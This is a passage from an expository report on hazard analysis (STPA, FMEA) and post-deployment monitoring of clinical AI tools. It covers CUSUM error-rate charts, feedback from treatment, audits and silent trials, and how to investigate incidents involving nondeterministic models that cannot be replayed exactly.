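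The IT team also receives no feedback from root cause analyses (the investigations that follow serious incidents), even when a rule directly contributed to the harm, so the people who could correct the rule may never learn that it hurt someone. Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a permanent owner, monitoring changes in guidelines and drug codes, and checking during investigations whether a rule played a part.

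The analysis includes no count of broken rules or injured patients. Many of its scenarios came from interviews with staff, who presumably already knew how few staff there were, so it is hard to say how much STPA added to the interviews. Leveson and Thomas developed STPA, so they are not neutral judges of it. The gaps the analysis identified are easy to verify, however, because anyone with access can check how far back a log goes.

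### From fixed rules to learned models

Most of these findings also apply to learned models, because they concern ownership, logs, vendor updates and incident reports. Some matter more for models, because staff can read a new version of a rule and compare it with the old one, but a new version of a model could change the advice for any patient. In Suzuki's tests, labels changed from one day to the next under the same model name.

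The main difference is how faults can be repaired. Boston's staff corrected the amiodarone rule the day after they found the fault, but a hospital cannot open a vendor's model and correct one line. It can block certain outputs, restrict the tool to some patients, return to an earlier version if the vendor still offers one, or switch the tool off. An analyst should list these actions in place of "fix the rule" and ask what information would prompt each one. If only the vendor can see the error rate for kidney patients, the hospital has no basis for excluding those patients.

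*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to tools that classify medical images and explain their answers. It derives 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions. These include accepting the tool's diagnosis without checking it and disregarding the tool altogether. The paper's six design guidelines include showing how reliable an output is, letting clinicians ask for more explanation, and pointing out when two explanations conflict.

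The study excluded poor data and algorithm failures from its analysis, so it covers what happens after a wrong diagnosis appears on the screen but not what caused it. One of its constraints is that clinicians must not rely too heavily on the tool, which a designer cannot test until someone defines "too heavily".

Hagiwara and colleagues also propose a new feedback signal, a warning when two explanation methods highlight different parts of an image. In 40 images of skin lesions, the average overlap between the two methods was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers class anything up to 0.4 as low. Given the small spread they report, at least four in five images would trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In their example, an overlap of 0.363 is meant to make a clinician doubt a confident diagnosis of melanoma, although it is well above the average. No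 clinicians have tested the design yet, and the researchers acknowledge that explanations can agree on a wrong answer.

Other researchers extend the control structure to include the model's development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found that only two modelled how developers built the component. Its proposed method, DeepSTPA, treats developers' choices about data, training, evaluation and deployment as control actions, and adds the layers of a neural network to the diagram.

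One adaptation of STPA was demonstrated on an automatic car brake that learns from rewards in simulation. In one unsafe control action, the developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward. In another, a setting in an image-processing layer is too large, so the network loses detail it needs. *RL-STPA* (2026) also reinterprets the STPA steps for systems that learn through trial and error.

For the anticoagulant tool, an equivalent entry would be "the developer releases the model when its test set contains too few kidney patients." The missing feedback is the error rate for that group, and the analyst can identify this gap before anyone is hurt. The developer is better placed to do this analysis than the hospital, which usually sees neither the training data nor the test set. The layer-by-layer part is harder to apply to a language model, because few people could say in advance what a given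 layer should do.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but these are their own judgments from a comparison on one braking system. They also rate DeepSTPA as more difficult and more expensive.

### STPA and FMEA in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy teams have applied both STPA and FMEA to similar processes. A 2025 review by Hindmarsh and colleagues lists one study that used both on the same process, a precise high-dose treatment called radiosurgery. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of them above the study's threshold for high risk. The STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios.

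STPA did not necessarily find more than FMEA, because a failure mode can have several causes, and each might count as a separate scenario in STPA. For example, another FMEA in the review lists 57 failure modes and 165 causes. *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the radiosurgery comparison differently, reporting that the two methods should not be expected to give the same results and that STPA helps with a new system whose failure modes are not yet known. Leveson co-authored the comparison.

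Foote and colleagues applied STPA at Massachusetts General Hospital to Ethos, a machine for which staff prepare a new treatment plan at each session from that day's scan. They identified 119 control actions and 496 unsafe control actions. The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor or missing training (15.9%). Most of the unsafe actions arose from interactions between staff and software rather than from software failure.

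A German team had earlier used FMEA for the same type of machine and listed 122 failure modes. According to Foote and colleagues, the team found after a year of treatments that some of its concerns did not apply and that it had not anticipated several failures that occurred. At Massachusetts General, by contrast, staff had seen no unsafe control action outside the STPA list in more than 600 treatment sessions.

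That contrast is weaker than it looks. The STPA continued through the first year of treatment, so the team could add problems as they appeared. Even 600 sessions without a surprise are compatible with a true rate of one in 200, and staff can count only the surprises they notice. The two hospitals also used different software around the machine.

The methods produced much of the same content. Foote and colleagues note that earlier analyses of the machine also identified staff who did not review all the information or lacked training. An FMEA can include such problems if someone thinks of them.

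STPA takes considerable time. The Massachusetts team of seven met for an hour each month for a year, and each member worked several hours between meetings. If everyone attended and "several" means three, that comes to about 340 person-hours. *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis. Neither study gives the time for an FMEA of the same process, so the difference in effort is unknown.

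The tomotherapy study examined a machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. The team derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 scenarios from 21 control actions. They treated the vendor's algorithms as black boxes and studied only what the hospital could control. This approach would also be practical for a hosted language model.

In one unsafe control action, a radiation therapist does not enter settings for the individual patient. In three of the nine scenarios, the therapist believes the defaults are suitable, a colleague has recorded the settings in the wrong place, or the software reverts to its defaults before treatment. The hospital planned to test how much the settings affect tracking and to write clearer guidance for staff.

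### Objections and replies

STPA gives no probabilities, so a team cannot use it alone to decide which problem to tackle first or whether a tool is safe enough. The anticoagulant analysis would list outdated inputs and model errors without ranking them, although model errors cause three times as many dangerous suggestions. Supporters reply that STPA is a worst-case method by design and that every scenario could lead to a loss. This argument is somewhat persuasive for silent errors, since a guessed rate may be worse than none.

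Teams still have to choose, and they have found other ways to do so. In the tomotherapy study, clinical staff rated how interesting each of the 595 scenarios was, meaning new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks, which left 61. Foote and colleagues set aside the 257 unsafe control actions that existing checks would catch and discussed the other 239. Their screening brings back FMEA's detectability rating, along with its weaknesses. A hospital could instead use STPA to decide what to look for and a random sample of outputs to estimate how often it happens.

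The results also depend on the analysts. Three STPAs of Ethos list 18, 119 and 496 unsafe control actions. Much of that range comes from differences in scope, since the shortest list covers only decisions during the treatment session. But two analyses of another machine, Halcyon, gave 144 and 110, even though one researcher took part in both. Foote and colleagues accept that another team might have reached different results.

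The four types offer some protection against oversights, because the analyst has to consider an omission for every action. The two English FMEA teams overlooked omitted doses, and an STPA table would at least have had a column for them. However, analysts cannot use the table to find a controller or a context that nobody thought of. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, yet they also write that their 22 scenarios cover the full space of relevant interaction failures. That claim seems too strong for a single analysis without clinical testing.

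The lists are long partly by design. The tomotherapy team ignored existing safeguards when it wrote its scenarios, so many of the 440 that staff found uninteresting described problems the hospital already controlled. A hospital can use these scenarios to see which of its checks are useful. A long list is also easier to update than it looks, because a change to the control structure affects only the entries connected to it. Foote and colleagues reduced their material further by coding 12 recurring causes and seven kinds of remedy.

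But those remedies can be disappointing. The most frequent at Massachusetts General were trained staff and oversight by physicists. In the wider review, which consists mostly of FMEAs, the usual recommendations were new procedures, extra checks and training, most of which add work. No study suggested removing a check. For AI advice, a long analysis would achieve little if its conclusion were that clinicians should review more carefully, because they miss many plausible errors.

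There is also little evidence that STPA reduces harm. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their changes lowered error rates, because they changed the workflow and the analysis at the same time. FMEA has the same problem, since many of the studies in the 2025 review did not clearly report any impact. The radiotherapy studies support the claim that teams can complete an STPA and find plausible gaps, which is more modest than Leveson and colleagues' claim that demonstrations in healthcare have proven the efficacy of newer hazard analysis techniques.

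Incidents could provide better evidence. Leveson and colleagues recommend that investigators ask why the hazard analysis failed to prevent each incident, then improve the analysis. At the VA, that would require the investigators' findings to reach the IT team.

A hospital can also test for a predicted feedback gap before anyone is hurt. It could change a laboratory code in a test copy of its systems, using fictitious patients, and measure how long the responsible person takes to learn of the change. If nobody learns of it within a month, the gap is real. If the new daily comparison raises an alert the next morning, it works for that fault, although the test cannot show how many bleeds the comparison will prevent.

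## Monitoring when harm appears late

A hospital can have a feedback path and still learn of a problem too late. Suppose the anticoagulant tool's error rate doubles on 1 January. The resulting bleeds may occur in February, and the people who monitor the tool may not see the records until the end of March. By then the tool has made another 5,000 suggestions.

### From the error to the response

The delay between an error and the response to it has four parts. First, harm takes time to develop. A patient on too much warfarin may bleed after three days, after two months or never. Second, someone has to record the outcome in a form the monitoring team can use, which takes longer if the patient went to another hospital. Third, enough cases have to accumulate to distinguish a higher error rate from chance. Fourth, someone has to notice the result, find the cause, and correct the tool or switch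 it off.

The first two parts make up the label delay, the time from an AI output until the patient's true outcome is known. This delay postpones the data by a fixed amount. If each outcome arrives six weeks late and the analysis needs three months of cases, the alarm comes after four and a half months. A hospital with twice as many patients would collect its cases in half the time, but each outcome would still arrive six weeks late.

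Routine quality checks can be slow. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes the German system, in which hospitals send in each year's treatment data by the end of the following February. The authorities compare each hospital's yearly average with a national target and intervene if it falls short. Up to a year and a half can pass between an event and the intervention, and a yearly average hides any trend within the year.

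Waiting for bleeds would not work for the anticoagulant tool. In the earlier example, its excessive doses cause about one serious bleed every two years if patients have monthly blood tests. Doubling the error rate would add one more every two years. If the clinic's patients already have 50 serious bleeds a year from all causes, the statistical method described below would take well over 1,000 years on average to detect the rise to 50.5.

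The hospital therefore has to monitor something that happens sooner and more often. It can have reviewers judge the suggestions directly, or it can track a substitute for the final outcome, such as the INR at the next blood test. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a substitute for imaging tools, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and software compares them with the tool's predictions. The review cautions that the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

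### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a change in an error rate as cases arrive. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and surgical departments use it to monitor surgeons' results. The chart keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct case. The chart raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

The hospital first chooses the normal error rate, *p*₀, and a higher rate it wants to detect, *p*₁. After case *t*, the score is

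*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *W*(*t*)),

where *W*(*t*) is ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the case was an error and ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it was not. These weights are log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better the higher rate explains the case than the normal rate does. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of good results cannot build up credit that would hide a later deterioration.

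For the anticoagulant tool, *p*₀ is 0.2% and *p*₁ is 0.4%. A dangerous suggestion adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score and an acceptable one subtracts 0.002, so about 346 acceptable suggestions cancel one dangerous one. At the normal rate, the tool makes on average 499 acceptable suggestions for each dangerous one, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate it makes only 249, so the score tends to climb. With a threshold of 5, eight dangerous suggestions in quick succession would trigger an alarm.

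The average time to detect the doubling depends on how fast the score climbs. After the change, it gains an average of 0.00077 per case. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the delay for high thresholds as roughly the threshold divided by this gain, which is about 6,450 cases here. That is too high for a threshold of 5, because it ignores the help the score gets from never falling below zero. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses for its simplicity, allows for this. In its basic form, for a threshold *b* and an average gain *g*, it is

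average number of cases to detection ≈ (*b* + e^(−*b*) − 1) / *g*,

or about 5,200 reviewed cases.

A hospital that audits 200 suggestions a month would need about 26 months to review that many. Over that period the tool would make about 173 dangerous suggestions, half of them due to the higher error rate. If reviewers checked every suggestion, the alarm would come after about three months, when the tool would have made about 21 dangerous suggestions. At three minutes per case, the smaller audit takes 120 hours a year and the full audit takes 1,000.

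A smaller rise in the error rate takes longer to detect. If the rate rose to 0.3% instead of 0.4%, the same chart would need roughly 15,000 cases. Hospitals rarely know the exact rate before or after a change. Wang and Xie explain that CUSUM detects a change as fast as any method can, for a given frequency of false alarms, only if both rates are known exactly.

### The price of a faster alarm

Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but produces more false alarms, which occur when chance alone pushes the score over the threshold. The two effects are very unequal. Raising the threshold by 1 adds about 1,300 cases to the detection delay, but multiplies the time between false alarms by almost three. For the anticoagulant tool, the same approximation gives these averages:

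| Suggestions reviewed | Threshold | Time to detect a doubling | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 a month | 3 | 13 months | 11 years |
| 200 a month | 5 | 26 months | 96 years |
| All | 3 | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| All | 5 | 3 months | 12 years |

The true times are somewhat longer, because the approximation ignores how far the last error carries the score past the threshold. A threshold of 5 makes little sense for the small audit, because 96 years between false alarms is longer than necessary. A threshold of 3 would halve the delay.

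The average time between false alarms can also mislead, because they come at irregular intervals. Hubig and colleagues set the threshold to limit the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. They simulate many sequences of cases at the normal error rate, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only, say, 5% of the sequences exceed. If the hospital reviews all the anticoagulant suggestions, a threshold of 3 gives roughly an even chance of a false alarm within a year, while a threshold of 5 gives less than one in ten.

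Their simulations also show that small hospitals can detect little. They modelled hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 relevant cases a year. Most of the charts had little power to detect a deterioration within the year, and in the smallest hospitals most never raised an alarm. The measures included a complication that affected about 1.25% of patients, six times as common as a dangerous suggestion from the anticoagulant tool.

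Errors in the labels also slow detection. Suppose software replaces the human reviewers and wrongly marks 1% of acceptable suggestions as dangerous. When the true error rate doubles, the apparent rate rises only from about 1.2% to 1.4%, which is harder to detect. If the threshold is adjusted to keep false alarms equally rare, the chart needs about 17,000 cases instead of 5,200. But the software can check every suggestion, so the alarm would come after ten months, compared with 26 months for careful human audits.

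A rise in the error rate may come from a change in the patients rather than the tool. In the earlier case where only kidney patients are at risk, the overall rate doubles if the hospital treats twice as many of them. A risk-adjusted CUSUM chart avoids raising an alarm for this change because it compares each result with the error rate expected for that kind of patient. But twice as many people are now in danger, so a hospital should probably keep an unadjusted chart as well. If only the unadjusted chart raises an alarm, the patient mix is the likely explanation.

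An alarm protects patients only if someone responds to it. If a committee that meets once a quarter handles the alarms, about six weeks will pass on average before anyone discusses them. The hospital can shorten this delay by deciding in advance who investigates and who has the authority to suspend the tool. Many suppliers offer little help with monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

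### When treatment hides the error

Even a complete and prompt record of outcomes can mislead, because clinicians act on the tool's advice. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients and correctly puts each one's risk of septic shock under ordinary care at 40%. Doctors give early antibiotics, which prevent 30 of the 40 expected cases. An analyst who compares warnings with outcomes then sees 90 apparent false alarms and a predicted risk four times the observed rate. A score that overstated the risk fourfold could produce the same data if the antibiotics had no effect.

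*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way around this for scores that predict what would happen under standard care. The method monitors only patients who received standard care, since the warning did not change their treatment. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their average outcomes would shift whenever clinicians became more or less willing to follow the score. The method therefore compares patients with the same predicted risk. If 20% of the standard-care patients with a score of 20% used to develop the condition and 30% do now, something has changed. A modified CUSUM adds up such differences.

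The method is valid if either of two assumptions holds. One, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the treated and untreated groups would have had the same outcomes under standard care. The analyst can also match patients on other recorded factors that influence treatment. The assumption fails if doctors treat some patients because they look ill in a way that nobody records.

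The alternative, time-constant selection bias, allows for unrecorded reasons for treatment as long as their effect stays the same. Suppose patients with a score of 20% really have a 20% risk, but only 15% of the untreated ones develop the condition because doctors pick out the sicker patients for treatment. If the true risk rises to 30% and the untreated figure to 25%, the gap stays at five points, so the analyst still sees the ten-point rise.

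Neither assumption can be fully checked from the data, and a deterioration could violate the second. Doctors who suspect a score has become unreliable may rely more on their own impressions, which changes how they select patients. When Feng and colleagues simulated this change happening at the same time as the deterioration, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%. They consider that coincidence unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when performance declined.

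Heavy reliance on the tool can also delay detection. In another simulation, clinicians treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the score deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because few high-risk patients remained untreated. When the score deteriorated equally for high-risk and low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

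The team also tested the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic. Monitoring began in December 2019. The score started rising around May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the alarm came late that year. The patients, their health and the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs had all changed, so the alarm did not identify a cause. The researchers had set the chance of a false alarm at 20%, which is high. They also assumed that outcomes are known immediately, so in practice any delay in getting labels would make the alarm even later.

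A follow-up study shows how much depends on what the hospital chooses to monitor. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The clinician can respond by booking an early follow-up appointment. The team compared three criteria:

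- The model's positive and negative predictions must be right often enough on average.
- They must be right often enough in each of several named groups of patients.
- The predicted risks must not be too extreme for any group.

Each criterion was tested with ordinary records and with data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. For the two accuracy criteria, weighting corrected for treatment. A patient who had a 25% chance of receiving the treatment they got counts four times, to stand in for similar patients who were treated differently. Weighting requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment. This is less likely when a model is accurate and trusted, because clinicians will treat nearly all the patients it flags. The third criterion needs no weights, but with ordinary records it still requires that clinicians' decisions depend only on recorded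 information.

Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the third criterion consistently detected deterioration best, but it can also raise an alarm about a model that was poorly calibrated from the start. Randomly assigning patients to a treatment, which is often hard to justify, sped up detection only in some settings. A chart that did not correct for treatment was the fastest when the deterioration affected everyone, partly because the model had seemed to get worse as soon as clinicians began to use it. In some other cases, that chart was among the slowest. These results come from simulations that included only some of the biases a hospital would face.

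Both studies deal with scores that predict an event, but the anticoagulant tool proposes a dose, so there is no predicted risk to compare with the outcome. A reviewer can instead judge the suggested dose against the patient's record, which avoids the problem of later treatment changing the outcome. The reviewer should not know how the patient fared, because a bleed can make a reasonable dose look wrong.

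### Four systems after deployment

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence on monitoring AI tools in live use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) provides some. It followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody retrained the models or changed their alert thresholds during the study.

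Kopanitsa measured discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients, measured as the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with too wide a gap between high and low risks. Each cell below gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

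| System | Label delay | Calibration slope | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care | 1–3 days | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| D: scans | 7–30 days | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 |

In Systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while discrimination (how well the models ranked patients) had hardly changed. A hospital that tracked only discrimination would have noticed the problem late. Poor calibration matters wherever staff act on a fixed risk threshold. If Kopanitsa's slope and intercept for System A describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% in the later period corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to about 8%.

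System D fits this pattern less well. Its discrimination fell the most of the four, and its early change in slope was small enough to be due to chance. Its label delay is also probably understated, because nobody can confirm that a patient avoided a 30-day outcome until the 30 days are over.

Kopanitsa then looked for signals that could be measured without outcomes. In all four systems, calibration tended to be worse when more of the model's expected inputs were missing, and in three of them it also tended to be worse when data arrived late. In A and B, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. In analyses that left out one system at a time, these operational measures explained 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patient population. The operational changes came before or alongside the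 decline in calibration.

A hospital can count missing inputs the same day, weeks before the diagnoses for System C arrive, but this count doesn't detect outdated inputs. In the warfarin example with the changed laboratory code, the tool always had an INR, but the values it used grew older every day. A chart of the INR's age would have revealed the fault.

The study has one author and covers one organisation, which kept the systems anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Kopanitsa warns against assuming the changes would be the same size elsewhere. The paper does not report how many weeks of warning the missing inputs provided, or how often they increased when the model had not declined. Without those figures, a hospital cannot work out how many false alarms such a chart would produce.

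Treatment may also explain part of the decline. If doctors act on warnings and prevent some of the predicted events, high predicted risks will look too high, which lowers the slope even if the model is as good as before. The two systems whose slopes fell most, A and B, were the ones that prompted staff to act, through an escalation list and a real-time alert. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it. Feedback would not easily explain the link with missing inputs, so the decline may have more than one cause.

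### Audits, test cases, overrides and silent trials

A random audit gives the fairest estimate of how often the tool is wrong, because every suggestion has the same chance of selection. But it protects few patients. With 200 audits a month, reviewers see 12% of the anticoagulant tool's suggestions, so they would see about five of the year's 40 dangerous ones, and may see them only after the patient has taken the dose. They also miss any error that the record doesn't reveal.

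An audit can detect harm much faster if the hospital knows which patients are at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates for one group of patients. If only kidney patients are at risk, reviewers could check just the 1,000 suggestions for that group, about 83 a month. The group's error rate would double from 4% to 8%, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would detect the increase after about 250 cases, or three months. That is as fast as checking all 20,000 suggestions. The hospital would still need some random audits, because a targeted audit misses every error outside the chosen group.

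Staff can re-run a fixed set of test cases on a schedule. These cases have no label delay because experts have already agreed on the correct answers. If a vendor changes the model overnight, the hospital can find out the next morning. The model's answers can differ between runs even when nothing has changed, so staff should run each case several times at the start and raise an alarm only when the answers vary more than they did in those first runs.

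The patients in a test set affect which problems it can detect. Suppose an update makes the tool wrong for 5% of kidney patients. A set of 200 cases with ten kidney patients has a 40% chance of including at least one of the new errors, while a set with 60 kidney patients has a 95% chance. Saved cases also bypass the live data link, so the tool could pass every test while using outdated INR values for real patients. Staff also have to send fictitious patients through the laboratory system to catch that fault.

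Clinician overrides, the suggestions that clinicians reject or change, are easy to count and available immediately, but they reveal only the errors that clinicians notice. In the earlier example with obvious and plausible errors, clinicians caught 17 of the 40 dangerous suggestions. Suppose they also reject about 2,000 suggestions a year for ordinary reasons, such as a patient's preference. If the number of dangerous suggestions doubled, rejections would rise by 17, which is well within the normal variation from year to year. Kopanitsa found no clear link between overrides and calibration in the two systems that recorded them.

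A fall in overrides is also ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading carefully. The hospital can tell which by planting known errors, as in the earlier test of whether two checks fail together.

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients and the hospital records its outputs but does not show them to clinicians. The outputs cannot affect treatment, so the outcomes are free of the feedback that complicates ordinary monitoring. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgment, so the outcomes do not show what would have happened without treatment. The hospital can run a silent trial before it introduces a tool, or run a new version silently alongside the old one and have reviewers examine cases where the two disagree.

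The trial does not test how clinicians respond to the advice, so it cannot measure the share of dangerous suggestions they would approve. A software update or a change in patients after the trial ends can also make its results out of date. In a three-month trial of the anticoagulant tool, reviewers would have to find about ten dangerous suggestions among 5,000. If the hospital reviewed only the cases in which the tool and the clinician chose different doses, it would miss those in which both chose the same wrong dose.

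### Errors that leave the average unchanged

All of these charts detect change from a starting level, so they do not flag errors that the tool has made at a steady rate from the start. An anticoagulant tool that steadily makes 40 dangerous suggestions a year would not trigger an alert. A chart of the overall error rate also cannot show errors shifting from one patient group to another. If an update corrects 20 errors in patients with kidney disease and introduces 20 in patients with liver disease, the overall rate stays the same.

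Rare and very serious errors are the hardest to detect this way. Suppose one of the 40 dangerous suggestions each year is a tenfold overdose, and an update raises this to three. The total rises from 40 to 42, which no chart of all dangerous suggestions would detect. Even if reviewers checked every suggestion, a separate CUSUM for tenfold overdoses, with a threshold of 5, would take about three years to raise an alarm, and the tool would have proposed about nine of these overdoses by then.

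For errors this serious, the hospital should investigate the first confirmed case rather than wait for a statistical signal. It may learn of that case only from a voluntary staff report. If the error does not recur when engineers repeat the request, later audits and test runs may find nothing wrong. The earlier suggestion of a fixed cap on dose changes would block the tenfold overdose the first time it occurred.

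## Investigating an incident that cannot be replayed

When a hospital confirms that its tool suggested a tenfold overdose, it usually investigates using root cause analysis, a structured way of tracing an incident to its origins. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US healthcare organisations and programmes, has required root cause analysis for serious incidents since 1995.

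### What root cause analysis assumes

*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* describes root cause analysis in four steps. Investigators collect records and interviews, chart the events in order, identify the causes and recommend changes. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* defines a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents. The method therefore assumes that investigators can reconstruct the event and that removing its cause will stop it from happening again.

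Boston's amiodarone alert met both conditions, since anyone could demonstrate the fault and staff corrected it in a day.

Critics doubted root cause analysis long before language models existed. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes "root cause seduction", the habit of searching for a single cause, and notes that many analyses stop at human error. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* cites work that found that mental health services rarely identify a root cause, and that argues the method is a poor fit for rare, complex events such as suicide.

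If a language model answers the same request correctly 49 times and wrongly once, the wrong run may differ from the others only in a random draw or in how busy the server was. An investigator cannot correct either after the fact.

### Replay as sampling

Suppose the tool gives a dangerous dose for one particular patient in 1 of 50 runs. An engineer who has the saved request sends it ten more times. The chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the engineer will probably find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the engineer needs

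*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 149 replays.

| True error rate for this patient | Chance that ten replays all look correct | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11% | 14 |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 149 |
| 1 in 500 | 98% | 1,497 |

Ten correct replays rule out only error rates above about 26%. A program can check 149 doses in moments, but if the outputs are free-text treatment plans, someone has to read all 149, which takes about seven and a half hours at three minutes each.

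A single replay can also mislead by producing an error that differs from the original. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, an automated grader scored ten runs for each patient. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent scores, and the gap between a patient's best and worst run averaged 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The grader's scores varied much less when it rescored the same output, so most of the spread came from the model.

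Replays also test the current model, which the vendor may have changed since the incident. If so, 149 correct answers could mean that the error was rare or that the update removed it, and a dangerous answer would show only that the current version can make the mistake.

### Three claims about one incident

People who ask for "the cause" of an incident may want to know whether this output was wrong, whether this configuration of the tool errs at a raised rate, or whether this error harmed this patient. Each question needs different evidence. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) adopts definitions that draw similar distinctions. An AI error can be a single inaccurate output, while a failure mode is a tendency to err repeatedly under certain conditions. An adverse event is a bad outcome during or after an intervention,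 whether or not the intervention caused it.

To show that the output was wrong, the hospital needs the output, the patient's record as it stood at the time, and a competent reviewer. Replays are irrelevant to this question, because a tenfold overdose recommended last month was wrong even if the system gives the correct dose fifty times today.

Showing that an error rate is raised requires repeated runs and a rate to compare them with. Suppose the hospital expects the tool to err once in 500 runs and suspects that it errs once in 50 for this patient. One error in 150 replays would be weak evidence, because at least one would occur 26% of the time even at the expected rate. Two or more errors would be better evidence, since they would occur 4% of the time at the expected rate and 80% of the time at the suspected one. The original error should not count towards the total, because it is the reason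 the hospital chose this patient.

The investigator can then look for what raises the rate. Suppose an old note in the record still lists a drug the patient has stopped taking. With the note, the tool errs in 10 of 500 runs, and without it in 1 of 500. At least 9 of those 10 errors therefore depend on the note, so the chance that the note caused the original error is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.02 − 0.002) / 0.02 = 90%,

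where *p*₁ is the error rate with the note and *p*₀ the rate without it. The figure is a minimum because the note may also have prevented a few errors. This is a useful sense of "cause", since deleting the note would make the error ten times rarer. But it is a probability, and no further replay can settle whether this error was one of the nine or the one that would have happened anyway.

The same formula applies to harm. In the earlier example, a month on too much warfarin carried a 3% risk of a serious bleed. If the right dose would have carried a 0.6% risk, the chance that the overdose caused a given patient's bleed is at least 80%. For the tool to have caused the bleed, it must also have caused the overdose. If the clinician would have ordered the same dose without the suggestion, the tool's error made no difference to the patient.

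Drug regulators have long dealt with this kind of uncertainty. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that a report of a side effect shows only a possible link to the drug, which is why regulators speak of "suspected" reactions. Investigating the link can keep a useful drug on the market if something else turns out to be responsible. The paper warns that hospitals may switch off an AI system without trying to find and correct the problem.

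### What to record at the time

Some of the evidence for these claims disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence about AI systems by how quickly it is lost. The processor's working memory goes first, as later requests overwrite it. Next is the full text that the software assembled for the model, including instructions and retrieved passages, which usually vanishes with the request unless the software saves it. An investigator who arrives a month later can therefore use only what the hospital decided to record beforehand. For the anticoagulant tool, that means at least the following:

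| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the model received it | Staff may since have corrected a weight or added an INR |
| Any passages retrieved from guidelines or notes | The same search may return different passages later |
| The model's version and the service that ran it | One version can behave differently on two services |
| Settings and standing instructions | Either can change the dose |
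| The complete output, as displayed | Replays may never produce it again |
| What the clinician saw, changed and ordered, with times | The dose ordered may differ from the dose suggested |

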